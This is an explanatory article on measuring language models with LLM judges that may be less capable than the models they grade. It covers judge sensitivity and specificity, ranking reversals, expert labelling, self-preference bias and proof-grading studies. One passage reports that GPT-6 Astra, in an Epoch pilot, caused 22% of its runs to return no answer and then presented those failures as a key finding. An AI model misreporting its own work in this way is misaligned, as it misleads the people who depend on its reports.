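# Evaluating models that may be more capable than their automated judges

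## What a judge's score measures when the model is better than the judge

Researchers measure language models by setting them questions and grading the answers. A program can grade short answers by comparing them with a key, but a competent person has to read a proof or a page of medical advice, which is slow and expensive. Evaluators usually have another language model grade these longer answers instead, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". They give the second model a prompt containing the question, the answer and some criteria, and it returns a verdict.

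The *model under test* is the model whose quality the evaluator wants to estimate, and the *judge* is the language model that grades its answers. An *item* is one question or task together with the answer to be graded. A *trusted label* is a verdict on an item that the evaluator accepts as true because it comes from an expert, an answer key or a formal check. The simplest verdict is pass or fail. A pass can mean that the answer is correct, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) also uses pass/fail verdicts for head-to-head contests, where a pass means that the answer beat a rival's, and for safety tests, where it means that the answer was safe.

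Judges are popular because they are cheap and fast, and because an early result showed that strong judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) still cites that figure when explaining why such judges have spread into health care. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either take the verdicts as the truth or adjust them with rules of thumb, such as averaging over several prompts. That may do little harm while the judge is far better than the models it grades, but a newly released model may well be better than any judge available.

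### Three meanings of "too weak"

People who object that a judge is too weak for a model may mean any of three things: the judge is less capable overall, it would get some questions wrong that the model would get right, or it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones on those questions. Only the third directly spoils a score, and it does not follow from the other two. A judge that is less capable overall can still be better at chemistry, and a judge that could never have solved a problem can sometimes check the solution.

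A recent case from mathematics shows how wide that gap can be. The Jacobian conjecture held that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant (a measure of how the map stretches volume near each point) is a non-zero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. To check it, one computes the determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and confirms that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls this an "extremely quick verification". He explains that brute force would probably never have found the map, because more than 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while a generic polynomial of the map's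 degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a proof assistant on the day of the announcement.

So a judge that could never find the map could still grade it correctly if it did the calculation, but it might not do it. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, John D. Cook (2026) asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample was found, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. Cook did not show Claude the map or ask it to check anything, so Claude was not acting as a judge. But a judge that relied on memory in the same way to grade the answer "the conjecture is false" would have marked a correct answer wrong.

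### When checking is easier than solving

A standard computer science example of a problem with easily checked solutions is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route through a network that visits every node once. Finding one can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed route only requires following it and ticking off the nodes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this task to illustrate a theorem that a model can learn to separate right solutions from wrong ones without increasing its own chance of producing a right one by more than a constant factor.

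On other tasks, judging is no easier than solving, and on some it is harder. If a question has only one correct answer, a judge that can solve it can grade a response by comparing it with its own solution, so judging is no harder than solving. If a question has many correct answers, a response that differs from the judge's solution may still be correct, so comparing the two is not enough. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of asking for two graphs that differ in structure. Anyone can produce such a pair by drawing one graph with three edges and another with four, but deciding whether an arbitrary pair differs is a much harder computation. The model under test can choose which correct answer to give, while the judge must be able to grade any answer it receives.

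Plain facts are an awkward middle case because a bare date or name comes with no working to inspect. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which one model was no better at recognising facts than at recalling them on a set of factual questions, although people find recognition easier. The paper attributes this result to the model having already learned those facts well. It also cites work on other kinds of task in which models were better at generating answers than at verifying them.

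Researchers disagree about whether a model can judge tasks that it performs badly. Some hold that it can, because comparing answers is easier than producing them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) replies that poor performance on a task still counts against a model as a judge of that task. The evidence on how judges grade favours this second view. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models (all old by now) grade one another's answers without an answer key, and found that the judges tended to work out their own solution and compare. On hard problems that solution was often wrong. In the hard set, 39.1% of the judges' rejections of correct answers contained a mistake of this kind. Even if an answer is easy to check in principle, a judge doesn't benefit from that when it solves the problem itself instead.

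### From verdicts to a pass rate

A judge's *sensitivity* on a given model's answers is the share of correct answers it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers it fails. If a judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, and the model gets 500 of 1,000 answers right, the judge passes 450 of the correct answers and 150 of the wrong ones. The raw pass rate is then 60%, while the model's true accuracy is 50%.

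In general the passes come from those same two sources, correct answers that the judge accepts and wrong answers that slip through:

p = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity)

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, starts from this equation and points out that the raw pass rate p estimates θ without bias only when the judge is perfect. (For particular values of θ the two kinds of error can happen to cancel.) Collecting the terms in θ gives a more revealing form:

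p = (1 − specificity) + J · θ, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The quantity J is *Youden's J*, which statisticians devised for medical tests. When J = 1, the judge makes no errors. When J = 0, the judge cannot tell right from wrong, in the precise sense that the true accuracy drops out of the equation. The judge then passes the same share of answers however accurate the model is, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness.

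*Judge bias* is the average score that the judge gives a model minus the model's true score:

judge bias = p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − specificity) − θ(1 − sensitivity)

The first term is undeserved credit for wrong answers, and the second is lost credit for right ones. As θ rises, there are fewer wrong answers to accept and more right ones to reject, so the bias falls even if the judge's error rates don't change. The judge above, with J = 0.6, scores a 50% model at 60%, a 75% model at 75%, and a 95% model at 87%. The models stay in the correct order, but the gap between the weakest and the strongest shrinks from 45 points to 27, which is J times the true gap.

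However, a judge's error rates change with the model being judged. Zhou and colleagues found that the specificity of one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, on mathematics was 0.68 for solutions by the weak Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 for solutions by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The weak model's wrong solutions tended to have visible flaws such as self-contradictions, while the strong model's were coherent throughout. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that judges also accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. A strong model loses credit for right answers that the judge cannot reproduce and gains credit for wrong answers that look convincing or that the judge would have given too, so it is hard to predict whether its score will be too high or too low.

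When sensitivity or specificity differs between two models, the judge can rank them in the wrong order, even if the judge is the larger model. Fiedler had two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, grade biology answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 71.8%. But Mistral Large passed only 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's, which put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind instead of 4.8 ahead. Gemma 4's grades put it 11.5 points behind. The error came mostly from a difference in sensitivity, as Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Its J on Gemma 3 was 0.09, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, which is an unusual way to grade. Both judges had the same sensitivity on Gemma 3 to three decimal places, which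 hints that something in the answers themselves, perhaps thin written reasoning, led the judges to reject correct ones.

A judge can agree with trusted labels on most items and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge passes 90% of answers at random, without reading them, the judge's verdicts match the truth on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Its judge bias and its J are both zero. Dorner and colleagues show that at an agreement rate of r, the judge bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, a judge can therefore reliably order only models whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). The best models' scores often differ by only a percentage point or two, so ordering them reliably would require agreement above 99% on each model.

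### How an accurate judge can rank models backwards

The worst case can arise under ordinary conditions. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions itself, gets 80 right, and grades other models by whether their answers agree with its own. The other models also get those 80 right, and differ only in how many of the remaining 20 they get right.

A model with a true accuracy of 90% agrees with the judge on the 80 questions the judge got right. On 10 of the other 20, the model is right, so the judge marks a correct answer wrong. On the last 10 both are wrong, and they agree because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. The model therefore scores 80 + 10 = 90%. A model with 95% accuracy shares only five of the judge's mistakes and scores 85%, and a perfect model shares none and scores 80%.

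| True accuracy | Judge's mistakes that the model shares | Score, if the model is right wherever the judge is | Score, if their errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 of 20 | 100% | 68% |
| 90% | 10 of 20 | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 5 of 20 | 85% | 77% |
| 100% | 0 of 20 | 80% | 80% |

The model ranked first in the reversed ranking makes all the judge's own mistakes. The 90% model's score matches its true accuracy by luck, because the judge's specificity on that model's answers is zero and its J is about −0.11.

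Dorner and colleagues prove the general result as their Proposition 1. Let a be the judge's accuracy. If the model is right wherever the judge is, the two agree on that share a. They also agree wherever the model is wrong, a share of 1 − θ, because the judge is wrong there too and each question has only one wrong answer. The model's score is therefore p = a + 1 − θ, which falls by one point for each point that the model's accuracy rises.

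The result depends heavily on how the errors overlap. In the last column of the table, the judge is still right on 80% of questions, but its errors are independent of the models' errors, and the ranking comes out correct, though with smaller gaps between scores. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong label at random, and it preserved the ranking almost perfectly. Real models probably fall somewhere between independent errors and the overlap that reverses the ranking. The reversal is worth taking seriously because earlier work on image and text classifiers found that a better classifier tends to be right nearly everywhere a worse one is. With more than two possible answers, two wrong answers can also differ from each other, which weakens the effect.

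The paper's examples use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and models that are now outdated. In the first, GPT-4, which was 84% accurate, graded Claude Sonnet and a series of fictitious improved versions of it, made by changing some of Claude's wrong answers to right ones. This setup comes close to meeting the proposition's assumptions, and the reversal appears. In a more natural test, Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, graded the ten models that led a public MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed.

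An evaluator who suspects that a model is more capable than its judge therefore has several decisions to make, roughly in this order. The first is how many trusted labels to use to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on this model's answers. If those are poor, the second is what help to give the judge, such as a correct solution to compare against. The third is whether to correct the raw pass rate with the trusted labels, which at best halves the number of trusted labels needed when the judge is no more accurate than the model. The evaluator can then consider adding more judges, though their errors may coincide. If nobody can supply trusted labels, the evaluator has to decide how weak a conclusion is still worth having.

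## Testing the judge against trusted labels

To measure how reliable a judge is, an evaluator needs a *labelled set* of items that have both the judge's verdict and a trusted label. The evaluator uses this set to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the model under test. Both estimates can change substantially depending on how the evaluator picks the items and how the experts label them.

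### Choosing and labelling the items

The labelled answers have to come from the model under test. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge can catch most of a weak model's errors and miss most of a strong one's, so measurements of the judge on an older model's answers are no substitute. Dorner and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that judge bias can vary so much between models that the evaluator has to estimate it separately for each one. Comparing two models therefore requires labelled answers from both.

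When the model is good, a purely random sample wastes most of the experts' time, because nearly every answer in it is correct. Oversampling hard items and suspected errors is better, but the evaluator must record each item's chance of selection and weight the item by one over that chance to restore the true proportions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which the judge fails 100 and passes 900. Experts label all 100 fails and a random 100 of the passes, so each labelled pass represents nine. They find 30 wrong answers among the fails and 2 among the passes. Without weights, the judge's specificity is 30/32, or 0.94. With weights, the 2 missed errors represent 18, and specificity falls to 30/48, or 0.63. Weighting also raises sensitivity from 0.58 to 0.93.

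The example also shows why the judge's verdict is a poor guide to where the errors are. Specificity falls when the judge passes wrong answers, and the estimate rests on only two such errors in a sample of 100 passes. The 95% interval for 2 in 100 is about 0.6% to 7%, so the 900 passes could include 5 to 63 wrong answers, and specificity could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.86. An answer is more reasonably suspect if the model answers differently when asked again, or if other strong models disagree with it. Some randomly chosen items from the rest still have to be labelled, because otherwise the count would leave out errors that raised no suspicion.

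The experts should not see the judge's verdict before they give their own. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people saw a system's assessment and then confirmed or changed it. They usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. Grading is still hard when the verdict is hidden. The same essay points out that two people will read the same rubric differently, and that graders revise their criteria as they go, which researchers call criteria drift. It helps if the experts grade a practice batch, argue about it, and write down the rules they settle on before grading the real items.

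Experts also need enough time and material to check the work as well as read it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI graded models on its own staff's tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An expert who read only the write-up could easily have approved it. Even the leading models still need this scrutiny. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on Epoch's tasks met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that led Epoch's index of model capabilities.

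Two experts should label each item independently, and a third should decide where they differ. The evaluator can then report sensitivity and specificity separately for easy and hard items, along with the underlying counts. Difficulty needs a definition that doesn't depend on the judge, such as the share of other models that answer the question correctly. A specificity of 0.63 overall might be 0.9 on easy items and 0.3 on hard ones, and the next model will probably make most of its errors on the hard ones.

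### Why one agreement rate is not enough

Evaluators often validate a judge with a single figure, the share of items on which it agrees with the trusted labels. Dorner and colleagues show that an agreement rate of r allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction (Proposition 2). The judge and the labels disagree on a share 1 − r of the items. The score is too high by 1 − r if all of these are wrong answers that the judge passed, and too low by the same amount if all are correct answers that it failed. With 90% agreement, a judge could score a model with 80% accuracy at 70% and one with 62% accuracy at 72%, reversing their order.

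The upward case requires the model to give enough wrong answers for the judge to pass, so its true score θ can be no higher than the agreement rate r. A very good model may not meet this condition. If a model is right 95% of the time and agreement is 90%, only 5% of its answers are wrong. Even if the judge passes all of them, it must also fail correct answers making up another 5% of the total to produce 10% disagreement. The judge therefore gives the model a score between 85% and 95%, which can underrate the model but cannot overrate it. In general, when θ exceeds r, the bias can be no higher than 2(1 − θ) − (1 − r).

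Proposition 8 shows that at any agreement rate from 50% up to just short of 100%, some combinations of model accuracy, sensitivity and specificity give a judge with zero bias whose verdicts have no correlation with the truth. One example is the random judge described earlier, which passes answers at a rate equal to the model's accuracy, θ. It agrees with the labels on θ² + (1 − θ)² of the items, which is 90.5% for a model with 95% accuracy and 98% for one with 99%. Agreement therefore rises as models improve, even if the judge never reads an answer. The random judge's average score is correct, but the evaluator cannot know that without trusted labels, and Dorner and colleagues show that estimating the bias in this case is as hard as estimating the model's accuracy directly.

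Researchers often try to fix this with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level). The random judge gets a kappa of about 0, but kappa also depends on how many answers are correct. For example, a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.6 has 75% agreement and a kappa of 0.50 on a model with 50% accuracy. On a model with 95% accuracy, its agreement rises to 88.5% while its kappa falls to 0.29. Its J is 0.5 in both cases because its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

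*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for choosing judges by J mainly because of that stability, or by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and so equals (J + 1)/2. The gap a judge measures between two models is the true gap multiplied by J, so a higher J preserves more of it. In the paper's example, 83 of 1,000 answers violate a safety policy. Judge A catches 63 violations and wrongly flags 133 harmless answers, while judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and the higher F1, another common measure, but A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

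Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking models in 75.2% of these choices, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1. But each simulated judge had the same error rates on every model, an assumption that failed badly in Fiedler's biology test.

A higher J also may not make a judge better at detecting a difference between models when items are few, because false alarms add noise. Suppose one model violates the policy in 8% of answers and another in 4%, and each judge labels 1,000 answers from each model. The measured gap would be about 2.5 points with judge A (standard error 1.7) and 2.0 points with judge B (standard error 1.4). The two judges are about equally likely to detect the difference, even though A's J is clearly higher. Balanced accuracy is a sensible way to choose between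 judges, but an audit should still report sensitivity and specificity separately, because the bias depends on each of them.

### How few errors a good model leaves

A judge's specificity can be estimated only from wrong answers, and a strong model gives few of them. A random sample of 200 answers from a model that is 95% correct contains about 10 errors. If the judge catches 6, its estimated specificity is 0.6, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 0.31 to 0.83. The estimate of sensitivity is far more precise because it uses the other 190 answers. If the judge passes 180 of them, the interval is 0.91 to 0.97.

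This may be tolerable for the model's own score, since wrong answers are only 5% of the total and the undeserved credit is between 0.8 and 3.4 points. It is a bigger problem when comparing models. With sensitivity at 0.95, J could be anything from 0.26 to 0.78, so if the judge puts one model 2 points ahead of another, the true lead could be anywhere from 2.6 to nearly 8 points. Even this range depends on the generous assumption that the judge has the same error rates on both models.

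Narrowing the interval to about 0.50 to 0.69 would take 100 errors, which would mean labelling 2,000 randomly chosen answers. Oversampling suspected errors narrows it with fewer labels. If the suspicions are accurate enough to raise the number of errors among the 200 labelled answers from 10 to 40, and the judge catches 24, the interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.74, or somewhat wider once the weights are included.

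### Questions the judge cannot answer

When the model may be better than its judge, it is especially important to report how well the judge grades separately for the labelled questions it answers correctly itself and those it gets wrong. To split the set this way, the evaluator has the judge answer every question and checks its answers.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran this test on six models' answers to 200 questions, 1,200 answers in total. Of the questions, 160 were new ones from finance professionals and 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Three expert annotators labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or not sure, and were told to mark an answer incorrect if any part of it was wrong. Five of the six models then acted as judges, either grading one answer or choosing between a correct and an incorrect one.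 The table gives each judge's kappa with the annotators when the judge had no reference answer.

| Judge | Choosing between two: judge had answered correctly | Choosing between two: judge had answered wrongly | Grading one: judge had answered correctly | Grading one: judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
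| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Every judge did worse on the questions it had answered incorrectly itself, and the stronger judges' scores dropped the most. Part of the drop in the single-answer columns could come from how kappa is calculated, if correct answers were rarer on those questions. That can't explain the drop when judges chose between two answers, because exactly one was always correct. Showing GPT-4o its own answer as a reference widened the gap, to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had got wrong, while a correct human reference closed most of the gap.

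These models are old, and GPT-4o was the best of the six at answering the finance questions, so it was mostly grading weaker models. The result is still worrying for cases where the model is better than its judge. Such a model outperforms the judge by correctly answering questions that the judge gets wrong, and the judges in this study could barely grade those questions, which an average over all questions would hide.

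*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that selecting judges by exam performance would have picked the wrong models. Eight models and 42 people answered three essay questions in the style of the Thai bar exam, and three examiners graded them without knowing that any candidate was a model. The same eight models then judged 15 answers that all three examiners had graded. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest exam mark of the eight models, 8 out of 30, but was the strongest "in-cluster" judge, well ahead of Claude 4.6 Opus, which had scored 20.

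But in-cluster strength does not measure accuracy. It is a judge's average correlation with examiners B and C, who mostly agreed with each other, minus its correlation with examiner A, who was much stricter on one question. A judge therefore loses points for agreeing with A. Grok's correlations with B, C and A were 0.48, 0.75 and 0.25, so it scored 0.36. Claude's were 0.74, 0.72 and 0.59, so it scored only 0.14, although it was closer to B and C on average and much closer to A.

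The simple average of each judge's correlations with the three examiners is 0.68 for Claude and 0.49 for Grok, and across the eight models this average rises with the exam mark (a correlation of about 0.7). Eight judges and 15 answers are too few to establish either this pattern or the inverse correlation that Akarajaradwong and colleagues report, which they call exploratory and not significant. The judges also saw the official answer, so the study does not show how a judge grades a question that it could not solve unaided.

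### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers, or those of related models. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges on average passed more wrong answers when the answers were their own. That alone doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge's own wrong answers are all to questions it cannot answer, where its grading is weakest. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a fairer baseline, which is how often the judge favours a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. Self-preference is then the amount by which the judge favours its own wrong answers more often than that.

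*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for quality by comparing how a judge and outside judges rank the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Removing the grading rubric did not weaken the effect. Revealing which model wrote which answer reduced it by only about 8%, so the obvious safeguard of hiding the names would have achieved very little.

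Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. In their blind test, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after they controlled for quality and the judge's severity. When answers were labeled, judges raised the scores of those marked as their own and lowered the scores of those marked as another's, regardless of who had produced them.

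The two findings may be compatible. Chae and colleagues had judges grade selections instead of generated text, which leaves little style to recognise. A long medical answer has more, so a judge may recognise its author even when the answer is unlabelled. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) fits this reading. It reports stronger self-preference where a judge recognised an output as its own, and the effect grew with answer length on both a medical and a coding benchmark.

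Using a different model as the judge prevents a model from grading its own answers, but the judge may still favour models that behave similarly to it, as judges did in earlier work cited by *Who Judges Matters* (2026). Measuring the judge's specificity separately for each model is a more dependable check. If a judge passes 60% of one model's wrong answers and 30% of another's, the comparison is unfair whatever the cause.

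### When the experts may be wrong

Small error rates among the experts greatly distort the judge's measured specificity when the model is good. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and a single expert mislabels 5% of items at random. On average, the expert marks 47.5 of the correct answers as wrong and correctly identifies 47.5 of the 50 real errors. Half of the answers marked wrong are actually correct, so a perfect judge would appear to have a specificity of 0.50. With two such experts and a third to settle disagreements, the error rate falls to about 0.7%, and the perfect judge's apparent specificity rises to 0.88.

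This calculation assumes that the experts err independently. Experts with the same training may all make the same mistake, and the third will then confirm the error of the first two. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) raises the possibility that human annotations are in some cases no longer a reliable ground truth. This is a real prospect if the model's answers draw on knowledge that the people labelling them lack. A correct but unfamiliar answer would then be labelled wrong, lowering the scores of both the model and any judge that accepted the answer.

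Rechecking the items where the judge and the label disagree will catch some of these mistakes. The reviewer should see the case for each verdict without learning which came from the judge. But rechecking only the disagreements biases the result in the judge's favor, because every correction turns a disagreement into an agreement, and items that the judge and the experts both got wrong are never rechecked. The evaluator should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, and weight the corrections to account for the sampling. Answer keys need checking too. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers they took from MT-Bench, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

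Some disagreements between graders have no right answer. In the Thai study, three candidates reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules did not cover that case. Examiner A gave them 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while B and C gave between 6 and 8. On the other two questions, the examiners agreed with one another as well as three leading models did. Of the 26 models that served as judges in the full study, 22 scored the disputed answers at or near B and C's level, and none consistently shared A's reading. If a third expert had cast the deciding vote, the majority view would have been treated as correct, and every judge that sided with A would have looked inaccurate. It is better to amend the rules and relabel those items, or to report them as unresolved.

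Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of answers on which their annotators reached no consensus or agreed only that they were not sure. Excluding such answers is reasonable when studying judges, but it can mislead when estimating a model's accuracy. If experts find 800 of 1,000 answers right, 60 wrong and 140 unresolved, dropping the unresolved ones gives an accuracy of 93%. Counting them all as wrong gives 80%, and counting them all as right gives 94%. This range is much wider than the gap between most leading models.

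## Where automated judges fail on mathematical proofs

One false step can invalidate a proof, even if the rest is correct and well written. A grader therefore has to follow the whole argument, especially because a valid proof may share few steps with the expected one.

A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning is valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 people with olympiad backgrounds grade 5,062 proofs written by language models for 1,010 problems, mostly from school competitions. On problems with a final answer, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. The models also rarely reported that they could not solve a problem, doing so in only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions.

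Experts miss errors too. When two experts graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each is wrong on about 5% of proofs if their mistakes are independent. Most disagreements arose because one expert had overlooked an error.

### QEDBench

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) tested automated judges on 272 problems from ten fields of university mathematics, at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote the proofs: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research. 48 experts with doctoral training spent more than 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. They scored proofs at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, which allows a small oversight but no actual error. Their instructions were to give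 full credit to any complete proof, whatever its method.

Seven judges graded the same proofs on the same scale, each using two rubrics per problem. The expert rubric, which the human graders also used, lets a proof cite standard theorems and skip steps a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric penalises a proof for using advanced theorems without deriving them.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. With the expert rubric, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1% and DeepSeek-V3 72.2%. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate came closest to the experts' partly because some of its errors cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs, which added 12.8 percentage points to its pass rate, and failed 12.3% of the valid ones, which subtracted 8.3. GPT-5.2 Pro was slightly better at telling valid proofs from flawed ones, with a Youden's J of about 0.53 against DeepSeek-V3's 0.48,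 even though its pass rate was further from the experts'.

Agreement rates also hide most of the difference between judges, as the results for the course-specific rubric show.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Valid proofs passed | Flawed proofs failed | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 81.6% | 89.0% | 65.6% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.7% | 92.3% | 58.9% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5% | 92.1% | 58.5% | 0.51 |
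| Grok 4 | 80.6% | 89.9% | 60.6% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.9% | 83.9% | 64.9% | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 76.9% | 93.7% | 40.5% | 0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.9% | 96.6% | 27.9% | 0.25 |

The best and worst judges differ by less than seven percentage points in their agreement with the experts, but one has more than twice the J of the other. A judge that passed every proof unread would agree with the experts 67.7% of the time. The table slightly understates the performance of strict judges, because a judge that followed the course-specific rubric would fail some proofs that the experts passed under the other rubric.

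The experts' average score was 0.795. Under the expert rubric, Llama 4 Maverick's average was 0.106 higher, Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.083 higher, and GPT-5.2 Pro's was 0.035 higher. The figures in the paper's abstract are much larger because they are for each judge's worst field: +0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, +0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, +0.30 for Qwen and +0.36 for Llama.

Changing the rubric made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course-specific one. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that a judge's own standard for a good proof largely overrides its instructions. That may be right, but the correlations would also be similar if few proofs relied on advanced theorems.

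Newer models have since surpassed all seven judges, and Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 Max and DeepSeek-V3 were already dated when the study came out. The solvers are about as old, so the results are better evidence of how well judges grade proofs by models of their own generation than of how often current judges err.

### Harder fields and stronger solvers

The judges overscored proofs most in combinatorics, where Llama scored them 0.36 higher than the experts did and Qwen 0.30 higher. Combinatorics was also one of the hardest fields for the solvers. Experts passed 72.7% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's combinatorics proofs, 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's. All three percentages are multiples of 1/11, so the field may have had as few as 11 problems. In complex analysis, by contrast, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs 0.14 and 0.15 lower than the experts did.

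A judge with fixed error rates inflates the pass rate more when more of the proofs are wrong, so the judges' generosity in combinatorics does not prove that they are worse at grading combinatorics. At its overall error rates, Llama 4 Maverick would raise the pass rate by 44 points in a field where 40% of proofs are valid, but by only 5 points where 90% are. The judges' harshness in complex analysis looks more like a real difference in standards. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted unstated steps in routine integrals, while the judges required every step to be written out.

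It is less clear whether the judges did worse on stronger solvers, because the published error rates pool all five solvers. GPT-5.2 Pro gave the proofs of Gemini 3.0 Pro, the strongest solver, an average score of 0.93, while the experts gave them 0.91. This error of 0.02 is smaller than GPT-5.2 Pro's error of 0.035 across all solvers, but the experts deducted only 0.09 from Gemini's proofs, compared with 0.205 from the average proof, so there was less to get wrong. Relative to those deductions, the two errors are about the same size, which neither confirms nor contradicts the finding by Zhou and colleagues that strong models' mistakes are harder to catch.

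### A flawed proof that scored 0.9

One of the graph theory problems shows what a judge can miss. A plane graph is a network drawn without crossing edges, and it divides the plane into regions called faces, including the unbounded one outside. Its *dual* has a vertex in each face and an edge crossing each original edge, which joins the vertices on either side. The faces of the dual match the vertices of the original one to one only if the original graph is connected. None of the five solvers' proofs used that condition, and the experts gave each proof a score of 0.5.

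Two separate triangles are a counterexample to the claim. They have six vertices, six edges and three faces (the inside of each triangle, and the outside). The dual therefore has three vertices and six edges. By Euler's formula for connected plane graphs, faces = edges − vertices + 2, the dual has five faces, which cannot match the original graph's six vertices.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, gave one of these proofs 0.9 and called its construction "mathematically sound". A reader who pictures a connected graph will find nothing wrong with the proof, because the error is a missing assumption, not a false line. The judge also praised the proof for noting that each edge borders exactly two faces, but an edge that lies on no cycle has the same face on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had left out the connectedness condition in its own solution, so it also failed to catch a mistake that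 it makes itself.

Sometimes a judge finds the error and awards marks anyway. In one problem, solvers had to find a function that belongs to exactly one Lebesgue space (a class of functions that meet a particular integrability condition). GPT-5.2 Pro correctly explained why one solver's function could not work, but still gave the solution 0.5. It also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to submissions that contained only the question and an error message, which the experts had scored at 0. Undeserved partial credit inflates average scores but not pass rates, which is a reason to prefer pass rates. It does not explain all the leniency, since the most lenient judges still passed many flawed proofs when Gonzalez and colleagues asked for a pass or fail.

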